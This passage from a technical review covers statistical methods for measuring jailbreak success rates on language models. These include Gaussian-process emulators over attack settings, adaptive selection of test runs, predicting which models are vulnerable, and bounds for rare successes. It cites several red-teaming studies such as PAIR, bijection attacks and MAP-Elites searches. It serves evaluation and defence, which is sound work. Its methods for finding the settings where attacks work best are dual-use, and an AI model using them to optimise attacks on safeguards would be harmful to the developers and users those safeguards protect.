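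More runs at the tested settings can only partly narrow the interval at an untested one. Even if unlimited runs showed that the true rates at two tested settings were exactly 20% and 60%, the interval at the setting midway between them would still be 26% to 49%, because that setting was not tested.

The smoothed log-odds work less well when successes are rare. With no successes in 20 runs, adding 0.5 to each count gives log-odds of −3.7, or a probability of about 2%, while adding 0.1 gives −5.3, or 0.5%. For attacks that seldom succeed, it is better to use the binomial likelihood itself.

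### Stochastic kriging

Ankenman, Nelson and Staum (2010), in *Stochastic Kriging for Simulation Metamodeling*, extended kriging from deterministic simulations to stochastic ones. Their model for replicate j at setting x is

Y_j(x) = μ + M(x) + ε_j(x).

Here μ is the overall mean, M is a Gaussian process that describes the response surface, and ε_j is the noise in one run, whose variance can change with x. Extrinsic uncertainty comes from not knowing M, and testing more settings reduces it. Intrinsic uncertainty comes from the simulation noise ε_j, and replicates reduce it.

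The prediction uses the average of the replicates at each tested setting:

μ + k(x)ᵀ(K + V)⁻¹(Ȳ − μ).

K contains the kernel covariances between tested settings, k(x) contains their covariances with the new setting, and Ȳ contains the averages. V is a diagonal matrix of the averages' noise variances, each equal to the variance of one run divided by the number of replicates. The worked example uses this formula with smoothed log-odds in place of the averages.

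If V is zero, the predictions pass exactly through the data, but with noise they don't, as *A tutorial on kriging-based stochastic simulation optimization* (2025) explains. With noise, a lucky result at one setting therefore has less influence on the predicted surface.

The noise variances are unknown in practice. Ankenman and colleagues estimate the variance at each setting from the spread of its replicates, and recommend at least ten replicates per setting. They then fit a second Gaussian process to these estimates to predict the noise at untested settings.

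Applying this directly to successes and failures would cause a problem at low success rates. If the true rate is 5%, ten runs have a 60% chance of producing no successes. The estimated variance is then zero, so the emulator treats the observed 0% rate as exact. A normal confidence interval has zero width for the same reason, but here the error also distorts predictions at neighbouring settings. The binomial likelihood avoids this problem.

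The intervals also rely on the model's assumptions about noise. *Prediction Intervals for Simulation Metamodeling* (2022) points out that standard stochastic kriging assumes normal noise instead of estimating the shape of the noise distribution. An average over many requests is roughly normal when successes are common, but noticeably skewed when only two or three requests succeed.

### Learning the noise and the surface together

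*Practical heteroskedastic Gaussian process modeling for large simulation experiments* (Binois, Gramacy and Ludkovski, 2016) criticises stochastic kriging for estimating the noise separately from the rest of the model. An evaluator with only one run at a setting can't calculate a variance there and has to drop that run or use another method.

Their alternative fits two Gaussian processes at once, one for the response surface and one for the logarithm of the noise variance. Modelling the logarithm keeps the variance positive. A single likelihood covers both processes, so information about noise at one setting also helps estimate the noise at neighbouring settings. The method requires no minimum number of replicates, so settings with one run can contribute.

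They illustrate this with a standard data set of 133 acceleration measurements from simulated motorcycle crashes, taken at 94 distinct times. Many of these times have only one measurement and none has more than six, so stochastic kriging would not apply. Their method could still estimate how the noise changed during the crash.

Replicates also make the calculations much faster. Solving the equations for a Gaussian process normally takes time proportional to the cube of the number of runs. Binois and colleagues prove that the time can instead grow with the cube of the number of distinct settings, with no loss of accuracy. For 50 settings with 100 runs each, the main calculation would be a million times smaller.

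Binois and colleagues' software compares the final fit with a simpler one that assumes constant noise, and returns the simpler fit if it has the higher likelihood. This usually happens because there are too few data to show that the noise varies. They acknowledge that their approach gives a single best estimate of the noise and the other parameters, which does not express all the uncertainty that a full Bayesian analysis would.

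### What replicates add when requests vary

A separate noise model is unnecessary for a single request because the binomial likelihood already determines the variance. For an average over requests, the variance also depends on how much the requests differ.

Two configurations can have the same average success rate of 20% but different standard errors. In the first, every request succeeds on 20% of runs. In the second, a fifth of requests always succeed and the rest never do. If the evaluator draws 100 requests and runs each ten times, the standard error for the wider population of requests is 1.3 points under the first configuration and 4 points under the second.

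A binomial emulator that pools the 1,000 runs would assign both configurations a sampling error of 1.3 points, and so would fit chance variation at the second configuration as if it were an effect of the settings. Repeated runs of each request reveal the difference between the configurations, because under the second all ten runs of a request agree.

One solution is to treat each request's average as a single observation and let a heteroscedastic Gaussian process learn the variance at each configuration. Another is to extend the model for counts:

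logit p(q, x) = f(x) + u_q + g_q(x).

The function f is the same for all requests, and u_q describes how easy request q is overall. The last term, g_q, is another Gaussian process that allows the effect of the settings to differ between requests. Chouldechova and colleagues found such differences for temperature. Estimating g_q requires running the same request at several settings, and estimating its size separately from noise requires repeated runs at some of those settings.

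The evaluator also has to decide whether to use the same requests at every configuration. Reusing them resembles common random numbers, a simulation technique in which every setting uses the same random draws. According to *Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation* (2020), common random numbers harm prediction, although they can help with optimization. If the shared requests happen to be easy, the estimated success rate is too high at every configuration. Because these errors don't cancel between neighbouring settings, an emulator that assumes independent noise will be overconfident about the overall success rate.

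Shared requests still make comparisons between configurations more precise. Including u_q in the model keeps that precision and widens the intervals for the overall level. The problem doesn't arise if the evaluator cares only about the requests in the test set.

### Choosing the first configurations

An emulator predicts best near tested settings, so the evaluator should spread the first tests over the whole range of settings. Designs that do this are called space-filling.

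The best-known method for spreading test configurations across the range of each setting is the Latin hypercube. To choose seven configurations, the evaluator divides the range of each setting into seven equal parts and uses each part exactly once, in a random order for each setting. The seven configurations then test seven different values of every setting, whereas a grid of eight configurations over three settings tests only two values of each. A common rule of thumb is to test ten configurations per setting. For five settings, that gives 50 configurations, far fewer than a full grid with several values of each setting.

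A random Latin hypercube can still leave large gaps. If its points lie along a diagonal, two settings rise together and the emulator can't separate their effects. Deng and colleagues describe several improvements, such as maximin designs, which maximise the smallest distance between any two configurations, and designs that minimise the correlation between settings.

The largest gap in a set of tested configurations is measured by the fill distance, which is the distance from the most isolated point in the range to the nearest tested configuration. For a sufficiently smooth function measured without noise, a mathematical bound on the emulator's largest error shrinks to zero as the fill distance does. This result supports space-filling designs in general, but the support is weaker for attacks, where the function may not be smooth and every result is noisy.

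Some attack settings take only a few values. If 20 configurations are spread evenly over one to five conversation rounds, each number of rounds appears in four configurations. This repetition is no disadvantage, because those four configurations still differ in their other settings.

Sürer notes that the common plan of running the same number of replicates at every configuration can put too few runs in the region that matters most. Sequential designs correct this by using the results of earlier runs to choose later ones.

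### Templates and other categories

The kernels above are computed from a distance between settings, but two prompt templates have no natural distance between them. Fitting a separate emulator to each template avoids the problem but shares no information between templates. A compromise is to multiply the kernel for the numerical settings by a correlation ρ whenever two configurations use different templates. The templates have unrelated surfaces when ρ is 0 and the same surface when ρ is 1.

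Suppose template A succeeds on 12 of 20 runs, and the evaluator wants to predict template B's success rate at the same numerical settings. With the prior from the worked example and ρ = 0.5, the prediction for B is 54% with an interval of 9% to 93%, which is barely narrower than the interval with no data. With ρ = 0.95, the interval is 30% to 82%. Results from one template are therefore useful for predicting another's success rate only if the two templates' surfaces are very similar.

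The evaluator can estimate ρ by running several templates at the same numerical settings. The PAIR results on Mistral-7B suggest that ρ can be high, since all three templates became more successful with each added round. With many templates, using a single ρ for every pair would be crude, because some templates are close variants of each other.

### Checking an emulator

An emulator's fit to its own data is weak evidence that it will predict untested settings well. The evaluator should therefore run some configurations, exclude their results when fitting the emulator, and compare those results with its predictions. These held-out configurations should cover the range of settings in which the emulator will be used. Leaving out single cells of a dense grid is too easy a test, because each missing cell has close neighbours. If the emulator is meant to predict success on new requests, the evaluator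 has to hold out requests as well.

The first check is the size of the prediction errors. Even a perfect emulator would have some error, because the held-out rates are noisy. With 50 independent runs at a true rate of 20%, the observed rate has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, so a typical error of 6 points would be close to the best possible.

A low average error can also be misleading when most configurations fail. In the bijection grid on Llama-3.1-8B, an emulator that predicted zero everywhere would be wrong by only 2.7 percentage points on average, but it would miss both configurations that succeeded 17% of the time. The evaluator should separately check the errors for the configurations with the highest success rates.

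The second check is calibration, which means that 95% intervals contain the result about 95% of the time. The intervals for this check must allow for noise in the held-out runs as well as uncertainty in the emulator. A convenient measure is the standardised error:

(observed rate − predicted rate)/√(emulator variance + sampling variance).

These values should have a standard deviation of about 1. A larger one means that the emulator is overconfident.

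Measuring an emulator's calibration takes many held-out configurations. If its 95% intervals contained the result only 80% of the time, there would still be about a 21% chance that at least 18 of 20 held-out results fell inside them. A good result on 20 configurations is therefore weak evidence of calibration. Plotting the standardised errors against each setting can show patterns that the overall count doesn't, such as all the misses being at high temperatures.

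Neither check detects judge errors, because the same judge labels the held-out runs. If the judge wrongly flags more responses at high temperatures, an accurate emulator will reproduce that false rise.

### Ranking the settings

Once the emulator passes these checks, the evaluator can use it to find out which settings matter most. Sobol indices divide the variance of the success rate among the settings. The first-order index of setting i is

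S_i = Var(E[p | x_i])/Var(p),

where the settings vary independently over chosen ranges. It is the share of the variance that setting i explains on its own. The total index adds every interaction that involves setting i.

The four bijection cells discussed earlier, where a second example helped only with 26 unchanged letters, show the difference.

| Source of variance | Share of variance |
|---|---|
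| Number of unchanged letters alone | 9% |
| Number of examples alone | 40% |
| Interaction between them | 51% |

The total index is therefore 60% for the letters and 91% for the examples. An evaluator who looked only at first-order indices might conclude that the letters hardly matter and fix them at 18, where the attack's success rate never exceeds 6% in these cells.

Sampling noise inflates these shares, particularly the small ones. If the outcomes were independent, noise alone would account for about half of the 9% for letters. An emulator reduces this problem by smoothing the rates. It can also supply the thousands of predictions the calculation needs when there are many settings. The evaluator should repeat the calculation on several surfaces drawn from the emulator's posterior distribution to show how uncertain the ranking is.

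The ranking also depends on the range chosen for each setting. A temperature range of 0 to 2 will usually give temperature a larger Sobol index than a range of 0.7 to 1. The indices apply only to the chosen ranges and don't predict what an attacker would do.

### Distinct failure modes

*Embracing Ambiguity* (Long, 2025) proposes a different kind of emulator for harmful output, covering decoding settings such as temperature, top-p (which limits the model to its most probable next words) and repetition penalty. Long objects that standard Gaussian processes may smooth over distinct failure modes.

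The proposed alternative is a dependent Dirichlet process mixture. Each response belongs to one of several hidden groups, and each group has its own distribution of harm scores. The groups stay the same across settings, but each group's share of responses changes with the settings, the prompt and the type of user whose judgment counts. The model allocates the shares in order, so the first group gets a fraction of the responses, the second gets a fraction of what remains, and so on.

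Suppose the average harm score is 0.5 at two temperatures. At one, every response scores 0.5, while at the other, half score 0 and half score 1. An emulator of the average would predict the same score for both temperatures, but the mixture model would distinguish them.

This objection is weaker when the judge records only success or failure. For one request at one configuration, the success probability p then determines the whole distribution of outcomes, so there are no hidden groups to find. The mixture model could still help with graded scores, or with averages over requests that fail in different ways. A sharp ridge in the response surface is a separate problem because it concerns how p changes between settings.

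Long tested the proposal twice. The first test used artificial data with two decoding settings and three groups of harm. A heteroscedastic Gaussian process captured the smooth trends but underestimated the risk of the worst outcomes, while the mixture model recovered the true set of safe settings. But Long generated the data from a mixture, which favoured the mixture model.

The second test used an open language model and prompts that tend to produce toxic text, with ten responses per prompt. Average toxicity was low at many settings, but the worst responses were much more toxic at high temperatures with low top-p. This supports looking beyond the average. However, Long doesn't report whether the mixture model predicts better than a Gaussian process on the real data, and the prompts were not jailbreaks.

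### Emulators of language-model tuning

*BOLT* (Chew, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that an emulator can learn how a language model's measured performance changes with its settings. The paper introduces BoLT, a benchmark for testing methods that search for good training and prompting choices. The benchmark is based on more than 22,000 real evaluations of language models, and it replaces expensive training runs with emulators for two of its four types of task.

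One type of task varies seven settings for fine-tuning a model on mathematics, including continuous values such as the learning rate, whole numbers such as the batch size, and a categorical choice of which parts of the model to train. The other type varies the mixture of training data over two stages. Chew and colleagues tested neural network emulators on held-out configurations from a space-filling design.

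| Emulator and measured score | Training points | Held-out points | Rank correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning settings, 8B model, mathematics | 8,513 | 785 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Fine-tuning settings, 4B model, mathematics | 7,970 | 819 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Data mixture, following instructions | 5,931 | 788 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Data mixture, mathematics | 5,931 | 788 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Data mixture, coding | 5,931 | 788 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

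These results show that emulators can handle mixed numerical and categorical settings, at least with thousands of training points. Jailbreak evaluations usually have far fewer configurations, and with only 50, a neural network would probably do worse than a Gaussian process. The emulators also return a single prediction for each configuration, without an interval. Rank correlation and R² measure the accuracy of those predictions, so they don't test whether an interval would have contained the true value as often as claimed.

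For one problem, Chew and colleagues also emulated the noise. They ran 100 data mixtures five times each, calculated the standard deviation for each mixture, and fitted a smooth curve to these standard deviations. This is close to stochastic kriging, which models the noise separately. The noise emulator had an R² of 0.61 on its own training points. A standard deviation estimated from five normally distributed runs is typically off by about a third, so some of the variation the emulator didn't explain may be error in those estimates.

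They also ran several search methods on both the real training task and the emulator and compared how the methods ranked, a check that would suit attack emulators too. The rankings largely agreed after about 20 to 30 steps. Agreement was weaker on the problem that used the noise emulator, probably because one method relied heavily on the estimated noise. An emulator can therefore predict the average accurately enough but still be unreliable for decisions that depend on the variance.

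Chew and colleagues suggest that their approach could be extended to decoding settings. An evaluator could also apply it to attacks by replacing the benchmark score with the share of successful runs.

### Predicting which models are vulnerable

In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) predict attack success for new models rather than new attack settings. They sent the same prompts to 79 models and converted the responses to embeddings. They measured how far apart each pair of models' average responses were, then placed all the models on an eight-dimensional map that approximately preserved these distances. Models close together on the map should have similar success rates, just as nearby settings do in a Gaussian process.

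Each trial used 50 models to predict the success rates of the other 29. The true rates came from the full set of 2,622 prompts. One task was to identify the most vulnerable quarter of models using 50 prompts per new model, about 98% fewer than a full evaluation. The map alone reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.87, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.25. Combining the map with the success rate on those 50 prompts raised the area to 0.94.

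The map helped most with very few prompts. With a single prompt, the combined method gave 11% of the weight to the new model's own success rate, and with 50 prompts it gave 73%. This is partial pooling again, except that the estimate is pulled toward similar models instead of a general average. A map built from harmless prompts was about as useful as one built from a typical category of harmful prompts, so an evaluator may be able to learn something about a model's vulnerability without asking for harmful content.

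The method predicts whether a model will refuse more closely than whether its response will be harmful. For these figures, a response counted as a success if it contained none of 30 refusal phrases and had at least ten characters. This rule is similar to the phrase search that counted translations of the request as successes. Helm and colleagues also used a language-model judge on a subset of prompts, and the two sets of success rates had a correlation of 0.86 across models. That is enough to rank most models, but the errors for particular models could still be large.

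A second collection, of 100 system prompts for one small Gemma model, comes closer to predicting across settings. The method still needs some responses from each new configuration, whereas an emulator over attack settings would need none. The two could be combined, with the positions of system prompts or templates on such a map giving a Gaussian process the distances that categorical settings lack. This would require a few harmless runs for each prompt or template.

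The relative success of different prompts is also partly predictable. In *Distillability of LLM Security Logic*, Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2025) trained a proxy model that correctly identified the more successful prompt in 69 to 79% of pairs whose success rates differed by at least 20 points.

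## Choosing which settings to test next

In an adaptive design, the evaluator chooses the next runs with an acquisition rule, a formula that scores each candidate setting using the results so far. The right rule depends on whether the evaluator wants to estimate the average success rate over all settings, find the setting where the attack works best, or identify the settings where the success rate exceeds some limit.

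Suppose an emulator gives these predictions for four settings, and the limit is 20%.

| Setting | Predicted success rate | Standard deviation of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 1 point |
| B | 22% | 7 points |
| C | 40% | 12 points |
| D | 60% | 5 points |

To estimate the average, the evaluator should test C next, because its uncertainty adds most to the uncertainty of the average. To find the most successful setting, a common rule is to test the one with the highest μ(x) + 1.96σ(x), where μ is the prediction and σ its standard deviation. This value is 70% for D and 64% for C, so the evaluator should test D. To map which settings lie above or below the limit, the evaluator should test B, because it has a 39% chance of lying below the limit, compared with 5% for C, and there is little doubt about the other two settings.

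### Dividing runs among settings

With K settings and nₖ independent runs at setting k, the equally weighted average of the success rates has a variance of

(1/K²) × Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)/nₖ.

One more run at setting k lowers its term in the sum by about pₖ(1 − pₖ)/nₖ². If this reduction were larger at one setting than at another, moving a run from the second to the first would lower the variance. The best division of runs therefore makes the reductions equal, so nₖ is proportional to √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)).

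For success probabilities of 50%, 10% and 1%, these square roots are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10, so 180 runs split into about 100, 60 and 20. The standard error of the average is then 2.2 points, compared with 2.5 points for 60 runs at each setting. An equal split would need about 234 runs to reach 2.2 points.

The rule uses the success probabilities that the evaluator is trying to estimate, so it needs rough estimates from a pilot. Ten pilot runs at the 1% setting have a 90% chance of producing no successes, and the formula would then give that setting no further runs. Adding half a success and half a failure to each setting's pilot results avoids this. If the pilot produces 5, 1 and 0 successes in ten runs each, the adjusted rule splits the 180 runs into roughly 85, 60 and 35. The standard error rises only to 2.3 points, so a crude pilot is good enough.

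This division works poorly for rare harms. With 20 runs, the 1% setting has an 82% chance of showing no successes, and the standard error of its estimated rate is 2.2 points, more than twice the rate itself. An error of 2 points at one of the three settings moves the average by less than a point, but the difference between 0.1% and 2% matters a great deal if an attacker can make hundreds of attempts. Equal relative precision at all three settings would require about 2, 15 and 163 runs, and the 1% setting would still have a standard error of 0.8 points.

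### Why the raw rate from a search is too high

Suppose the four predictions in the first table are exactly right, so the true average is 31%. An evaluator looking for the most successful setting might do 10 runs on A, 20 on B, 50 on C and 120 on D. The expected success rate across these 200 runs is 48%, because most of them used settings where the attack works best. The raw rate therefore depends on how the evaluator divided the runs among settings as well as on the model.

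One correction is to weight each run by the share of runs its setting should have had, divided by the share it got. Runs at A then count 5 times, runs at B 2.5 times, runs at C once and runs at D 0.42 times. If the evaluator had fixed the number of runs at each setting in advance, the weighted average would be correct on average, with a standard error of 3.4 points, compared with 2.9 if the runs had been divided equally.

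The weights are more complicated when the evaluator draws items one at a time from a fixed pool and never repeats one. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, use an estimator called LURE as one of their baselines. It gives the item tested at step m the weight

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1),

where N is the size of the pool, M is the total number of items tested, and qₘ is the probability with which the evaluator picked that item. If the evaluator picks at random, qₘ is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1.

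Weighting requires every setting to have some chance of selection. A rule that always picks the top-scoring setting gives the others no chance, and weighting cannot correct for their absence. To avoid this, the evaluator can use a fixed share of runs, perhaps a fifth, on settings chosen at random. Another option is to fit a model to all the results and average its predictions over every setting, tested or not. The model does not need to account for why the evaluator chose each setting, as long as the choices depended only on results included in the data. But if the model is wrong about settings that were rarely or never tested, the average will be wrong too.

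The observed rate at a single setting can also be too low, because a setting that starts badly may not be tested again. If a setting's true rate is 20% and the evaluator makes a second run only when the first succeeds, the observed rate is 0% in 80% of cases and averages 60% in the rest, so its expected value is 12%. As with the best cell of a grid, the remedy is to make new runs after the search ends, with their number fixed beforehand.

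### Repeating a tested setting or trying a new one

An evaluator who wants an accurate emulator over the whole range has to divide runs between repeating tested settings and trying new ones. Binois and colleagues address this choice in *Replication or exploration?* (2017). As Sürer describes their method, it adds one run at a time, at whichever tested or new setting minimises the emulator's integrated mean squared prediction error. In symbols, the next setting is the x that minimises

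∫ σ²(z | x) dz,

where σ²(z | x) is the emulator's variance at setting z after one more run at x. If the kernel and noise variances are known, a Gaussian process's variance depends on where the runs are and not on their outcomes. The evaluator can therefore compare candidates before running any of them.

The earlier worked example had 20 runs at setting 0, 20 at setting 1, a kernel variance of 2 and a length scale of 1. The table compares four settings for another batch of 20 runs. It assumes a noise variance of 0.2 in log-odds for the new batch and replaces the integral with the average over settings 0, 1, 2 and 3.

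| Next 20 runs | Average variance afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Repeat setting 0 | 0.86 |
| Repeat setting 1 | 0.87 |
| New setting 2 | 0.44 |
| New setting 3 | 0.33 |

Exploration is clearly better here because the emulator has almost no information about settings beyond 1. If the evaluator cares only about the range from 0 to 1, exploration has no advantage, because using the new runs to repeat setting 0 and using them to test the midpoint both reduce the average variance over 0, 0.5 and 1 from 0.20 to 0.14.

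The best division of runs also depends on whether success is measured as a rate or as log-odds. The noise in an observed rate is largest when p is 50%, but the noise in its log-odds is largest when p is near 0 or 1. Minimising the average variance of the log-odds would split the earlier 180 runs into about 23, 39 and 118, with most at the 1% setting, which reverses the division for the average success rate. An evaluator should choose the scale according to whether rare successes matter, rather than accept the software's default.

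Sürer criticizes this kind of rule because it can place runs in noisy regions irrelevant to the evaluator's question, and because it adds one run at a time even when many could be made in parallel. Both criticisms apply to attacks on hosted models, where an evaluator can usually send hundreds of requests at once. Her method chooses whole batches of runs and concentrates them on the parameter values that best match observed data. For attacks, the equivalent would be to concentrate on settings with a high predicted success rate.

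### Mapping where success exceeds a limit

Level-set estimation means finding all the settings where a function exceeds a limit λ. A standard acquisition rule picks the setting with the highest value of

1.96σ(x) − |μ(x) − λ|.

The score is high where the prediction is uncertain and close to the limit. For the settings in the first table, it is −15 for A, 12 for B, 4 for C and −30 for D. A positive score means the 95% interval contains the limit, so the evaluator can't yet classify the setting.

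Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry (2026), in *ATLAS-AL*, use a version of this rule, which they credit to Bryan and colleagues (2005), to find images that fool image classifiers. They argue that a method built to find one worst case recovers less of the vulnerable region, even if the evaluator keeps every query. They also point out that the boundary rule samples the interior of the region poorly, so their method adds a second rule that favours points predicted to be well inside.

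Both rules rely on the emulator's predictions, which can be badly wrong when there are many settings. Gibson and colleagues hold back some queries, measure the emulator's errors on them, and use a second model to correct the predictions. With a budget of 650 queries on one artificial function with 100 inputs, holding back 50 raised the F1 score for classifying points from 0.16 to 0.32. Holding back 375 lowered it to 0.03, because too few queries remained to fit the emulator.

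A boundary rule can also waste runs on a setting whose true rate is very close to the limit. Distinguishing a true rate of 22% from a limit of 20% takes about 1,650 runs, and the answer would rarely affect a decision. It makes sense to set a tolerance in advance and report each setting as above the limit, below it or undecided.

### Borrowing from earlier evaluations

ProEval, a framework from Google DeepMind, applies these ideas to test questions instead of attack settings. Its Gaussian process takes its prior from other models' scores. If several models tend to fail the same two questions, the prior gives those questions a high covariance, so a new model's result on one changes the prediction for the other. Without earlier scores, the method uses the questions' embeddings to measure their similarity.

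The evaluator estimates the new model's average failure rate by averaging the predictions over all questions, a method called Bayesian quadrature. The evaluator then picks the next question that most reduces the variance of that average. As with the rule for replication, the evaluator can choose a whole batch in advance because the variance does not depend on the answers.

Huang and colleagues report that ProEval needed 8 to 65 times fewer samples than competing methods to get within 1 percentage point of the true failure rate. They also give the errors for Gemini 2.5 Flash on nine test sets when each method could use only 1% of the questions (7 to 20 questions). The table averages those errors over the nine sets.

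| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random questions, simple average | 6.7 points |
| Adaptive questions with weights, four versions | 7.1 to 8.1 points |
| Random questions, prior from other models' scores | 2.7 points |
| Adaptive questions, prior from other models' scores | 1.5 points |
| Adaptive questions, no earlier results on the test set | about 7 points |

Most of the improvement comes from the prior built on earlier scores, which cut the error by 4 points even when questions were chosen at random. Adaptive selection cut it by another 1.2 points. The weighted methods did slightly worse than random sampling, probably because a few large weights dominate such a small sample. Without earlier results on the test set, ProEval's raw-embedding version beat random sampling on six of the nine sets but was no better on average. An evaluator testing a new attack, for which no other model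 has scores, should therefore not expect savings of 8 to 65 times.

Earlier scores can also make estimates less accurate. When Huang and colleagues built the prior from models that behaved differently from the target, the error rose by a factor of up to 100. ProEval therefore groups models with similar results and gives no estimate if the target's group has fewer than three models. A model with an unusual safeguard could easily have too few similar models for an estimate, even though evaluators most need to measure the jailbreak rate of this kind of model.

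Huang and colleagues prove that their estimator is unbiased if the target model's scores come from the same distribution as the earlier models' scores. Their error bound is informative only when there are more earlier models than test questions, but their experiments used 16 models and at least 700 questions. They also treat each pass or failure as a number with normally distributed noise. A Gaussian process designed for binary outcomes often did worse in their tests, though they did not explore it fully.

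To find failures, ProEval uses a different acquisition rule, which picks the input with the largest variance among those where μ(x) + βσ(x) is at least λ. With β = 0 and λ = 20%, this rule would pick C from the first table, whereas the boundary rule picked B. On a set of reasoning questions, 48% of the inputs chosen this way were failures, compared with 17% of randomly chosen inputs. On mathematics problems, the failure rates were 30% and 7%. Only the rates from random inputs estimate how often the model fails. These tests did not involve jailbreaks, and the four safety data sets in the first experiment measured agreement with human safety ratings, so neither result shows how well ProEval would estimate the success of an attack.

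### Adaptive runs in a refusal test

Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied refusals in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*. They sent 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench test set to GPT-4o-mini, using one fixed template. At temperature 0, the model refused 98 of them. They then sampled 50 responses to each request at temperature 1 and estimated how many requests had a refusal probability above 95%. The most probable number was 94, so the single run at temperature 0 missed some requests that the model sometimes answers.

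Each request's refusal probability had its own Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. Under this prior, 10 refusals in 10 runs give only a 70% chance that the refusal probability exceeds 95%. That chance is 98% after 50 refusals in 50 runs and 84% after 49. The 95% threshold is lenient if an attacker can retry, because a request that the model refuses exactly 95% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts.

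To save runs, Longjohn and colleagues also chose requests adaptively. If γ is the chance that a request's refusal probability exceeds the threshold, the variance of the number of such requests is the sum of γ(1 − γ) over all requests. They give the next run to the request where they expect it to reduce this sum most. A request that the model refused in all ten runs adds 0.21 to the sum, and one that it refused in all fifty adds about 0.02. A request that the model has answered half the time adds almost nothing and gets no more runs.

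The expected reduction depends on the unknown refusal probability. One version of the method uses that probability's posterior mean. Another, called Thompson sampling, draws a random value from the posterior each time, which spreads the runs more widely. In 1,000 simulated evaluations using stored responses, the researchers compared both versions with cycling through the requests in order.

Neither version had a significant advantage on the refusal test. Nearly all the requests had high refusal probabilities that took many runs to confirm, so cycling through the requests was already close to the best plan. Adaptive selection did help in a comparison of two models' answers to 80 prompts, where its estimated count settled after about 35 runs per prompt, while the count from cycling was still changing after 50. It also helped in a simulation where half the requests clearly missed the threshold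 and could be dropped early. Adaptive methods thus seem likely to save the fewest runs on a model that refuses almost everything.

### Maps that keep only the best prompt

Some searches are designed to find a variety of attacks. Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, divided prompts into a grid of 625 cells by how indirectly the request is worded and how much authority the requester claims. A search algorithm called MAP-Elites repeatedly altered earlier prompts, sent the new versions to the target model, and kept the prompt with the highest harm score in each cell. Each main search used 15,000 queries.

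The abstract reports "up to 63% behavioral coverage", the share of cells the search filled on Llama-3-8B, but the detailed results include a higher figure for another model.

| Model | Coverage | Filled cells with a harm score above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 63% | 370 of 394 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36% | 146 of 227 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 72% | none |

Coverage measures how much of the grid the search reached, not how often attacks succeeded, so high coverage does not mean that a model is vulnerable. GPT-5-Mini, for example, has the highest coverage but no prompt above the harm threshold.

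The share of filled cells above the threshold is closer to a measure of vulnerability, but it is not a probability either, because only the best result in each cell is kept. On Llama-3-8B, the search made about 38 queries per filled cell. If every query had an independent 5% chance of scoring above 0.5, the best of 38 would score above 0.5 86% of the time. A longer search would raise that figure even if the model didn't change. The map also counts every cell equally, although attackers won't use all prompt styles equally often.

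Results can also vary between searches. In three shorter searches on Mistral Large 3, coverage averaged 28% with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. Munshi and colleagues present their maps as a way to see where a model fails, and keeping the best prompt is reasonable for that purpose. To turn a map into probabilities, an evaluator would have to draw new prompts in each cell, run each prompt several times, and weight the cells by how often attackers are likely to use them.

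### When to stop

The simplest adaptive decision is whether to keep testing. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate only if the evaluator fixes the number of runs in advance. Many evaluators would instead check the results after each batch and stop once the interval excludes some limit. If the true rate equals that limit, the chance that at least one interval wrongly excludes it is about 19% with ten equal batches and about 37% with 100, using the normal approximation. The chance approaches 100% as the number of checks grows.

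A confidence sequence is a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate, however often the evaluator looks. After s successes in n runs, one such sequence keeps every value of p for which

B(s + 1, n − s + 1)/(p^s (1 − p)^(n−s)) < 20,

where B is the beta function. The numerator is the average probability of the observed sequence of outcomes over all possible success rates, and the denominator is its probability at p. If p is the true rate, this ratio starts at 1 and its expected value stays at 1 after every run. By a result called Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20.

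For 3 successes in 50 runs, the interval is 0.4% to 23.2%, compared with a Wilson interval of 2.1% to 16.2%. It is wider because it must remain valid whenever the evaluator stops. An evaluator who plans only a few checks can get narrower intervals by dividing the 5% error probability among them.

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released optstop, an open-source tool. According to Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop*, it keeps sampling where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. It uses hierarchical Bayesian models and handles binary, ordinal and continuous outcomes. Every test item stays eligible for sampling, so misleading early results need not permanently exclude an item. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents the tool as a response to evaluations becoming longer and more expensive while release cycles leave less time to run them.

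Stopping when an estimate is precise enough is safer than stopping when it crosses a limit, because the rule does not favor a particular result. A Bayesian model also lets the evaluator check results repeatedly during testing, since its posterior does not depend on the stopping rule. However, its intervals are then guaranteed to have their stated coverage only on average over the prior, while a confidence sequence guarantees it for every possible true rate.

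The definition of "precise enough" matters most for rare harms. Suppose the evaluator stops testing a setting once its Wilson interval is less than 10 percentage points wide. A setting with no successes reaches that width after 35 runs, while one with a 50% success rate needs about 380. If the true rate is 3%, the evaluator has a 34% chance of seeing no successes in those 35 runs, but an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A safer rule for misuse evaluations would require the upper end of the interval to fall below the highest acceptable rate, using intervals that remain valid when the evaluator checks the results repeatedly.

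## Estimating very low success probabilities

### What a test with no successes rules out

An attack that never succeeds in testing may still have a success probability above zero. If that probability is p, then n independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this happens 5% of the time:

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If n independent runs produce no successes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success probability is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 runs, the bound is about 1%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) uses the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end and so gives a higher bound of about 3.7/n, or 1.2% for 300 runs.

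At a success rate equal to the 3/n bound, n attempts would produce at least one success 95% of the time. A test with no successes in n attempts therefore can't rule out that an attacker who also makes n attempts will probably succeed.

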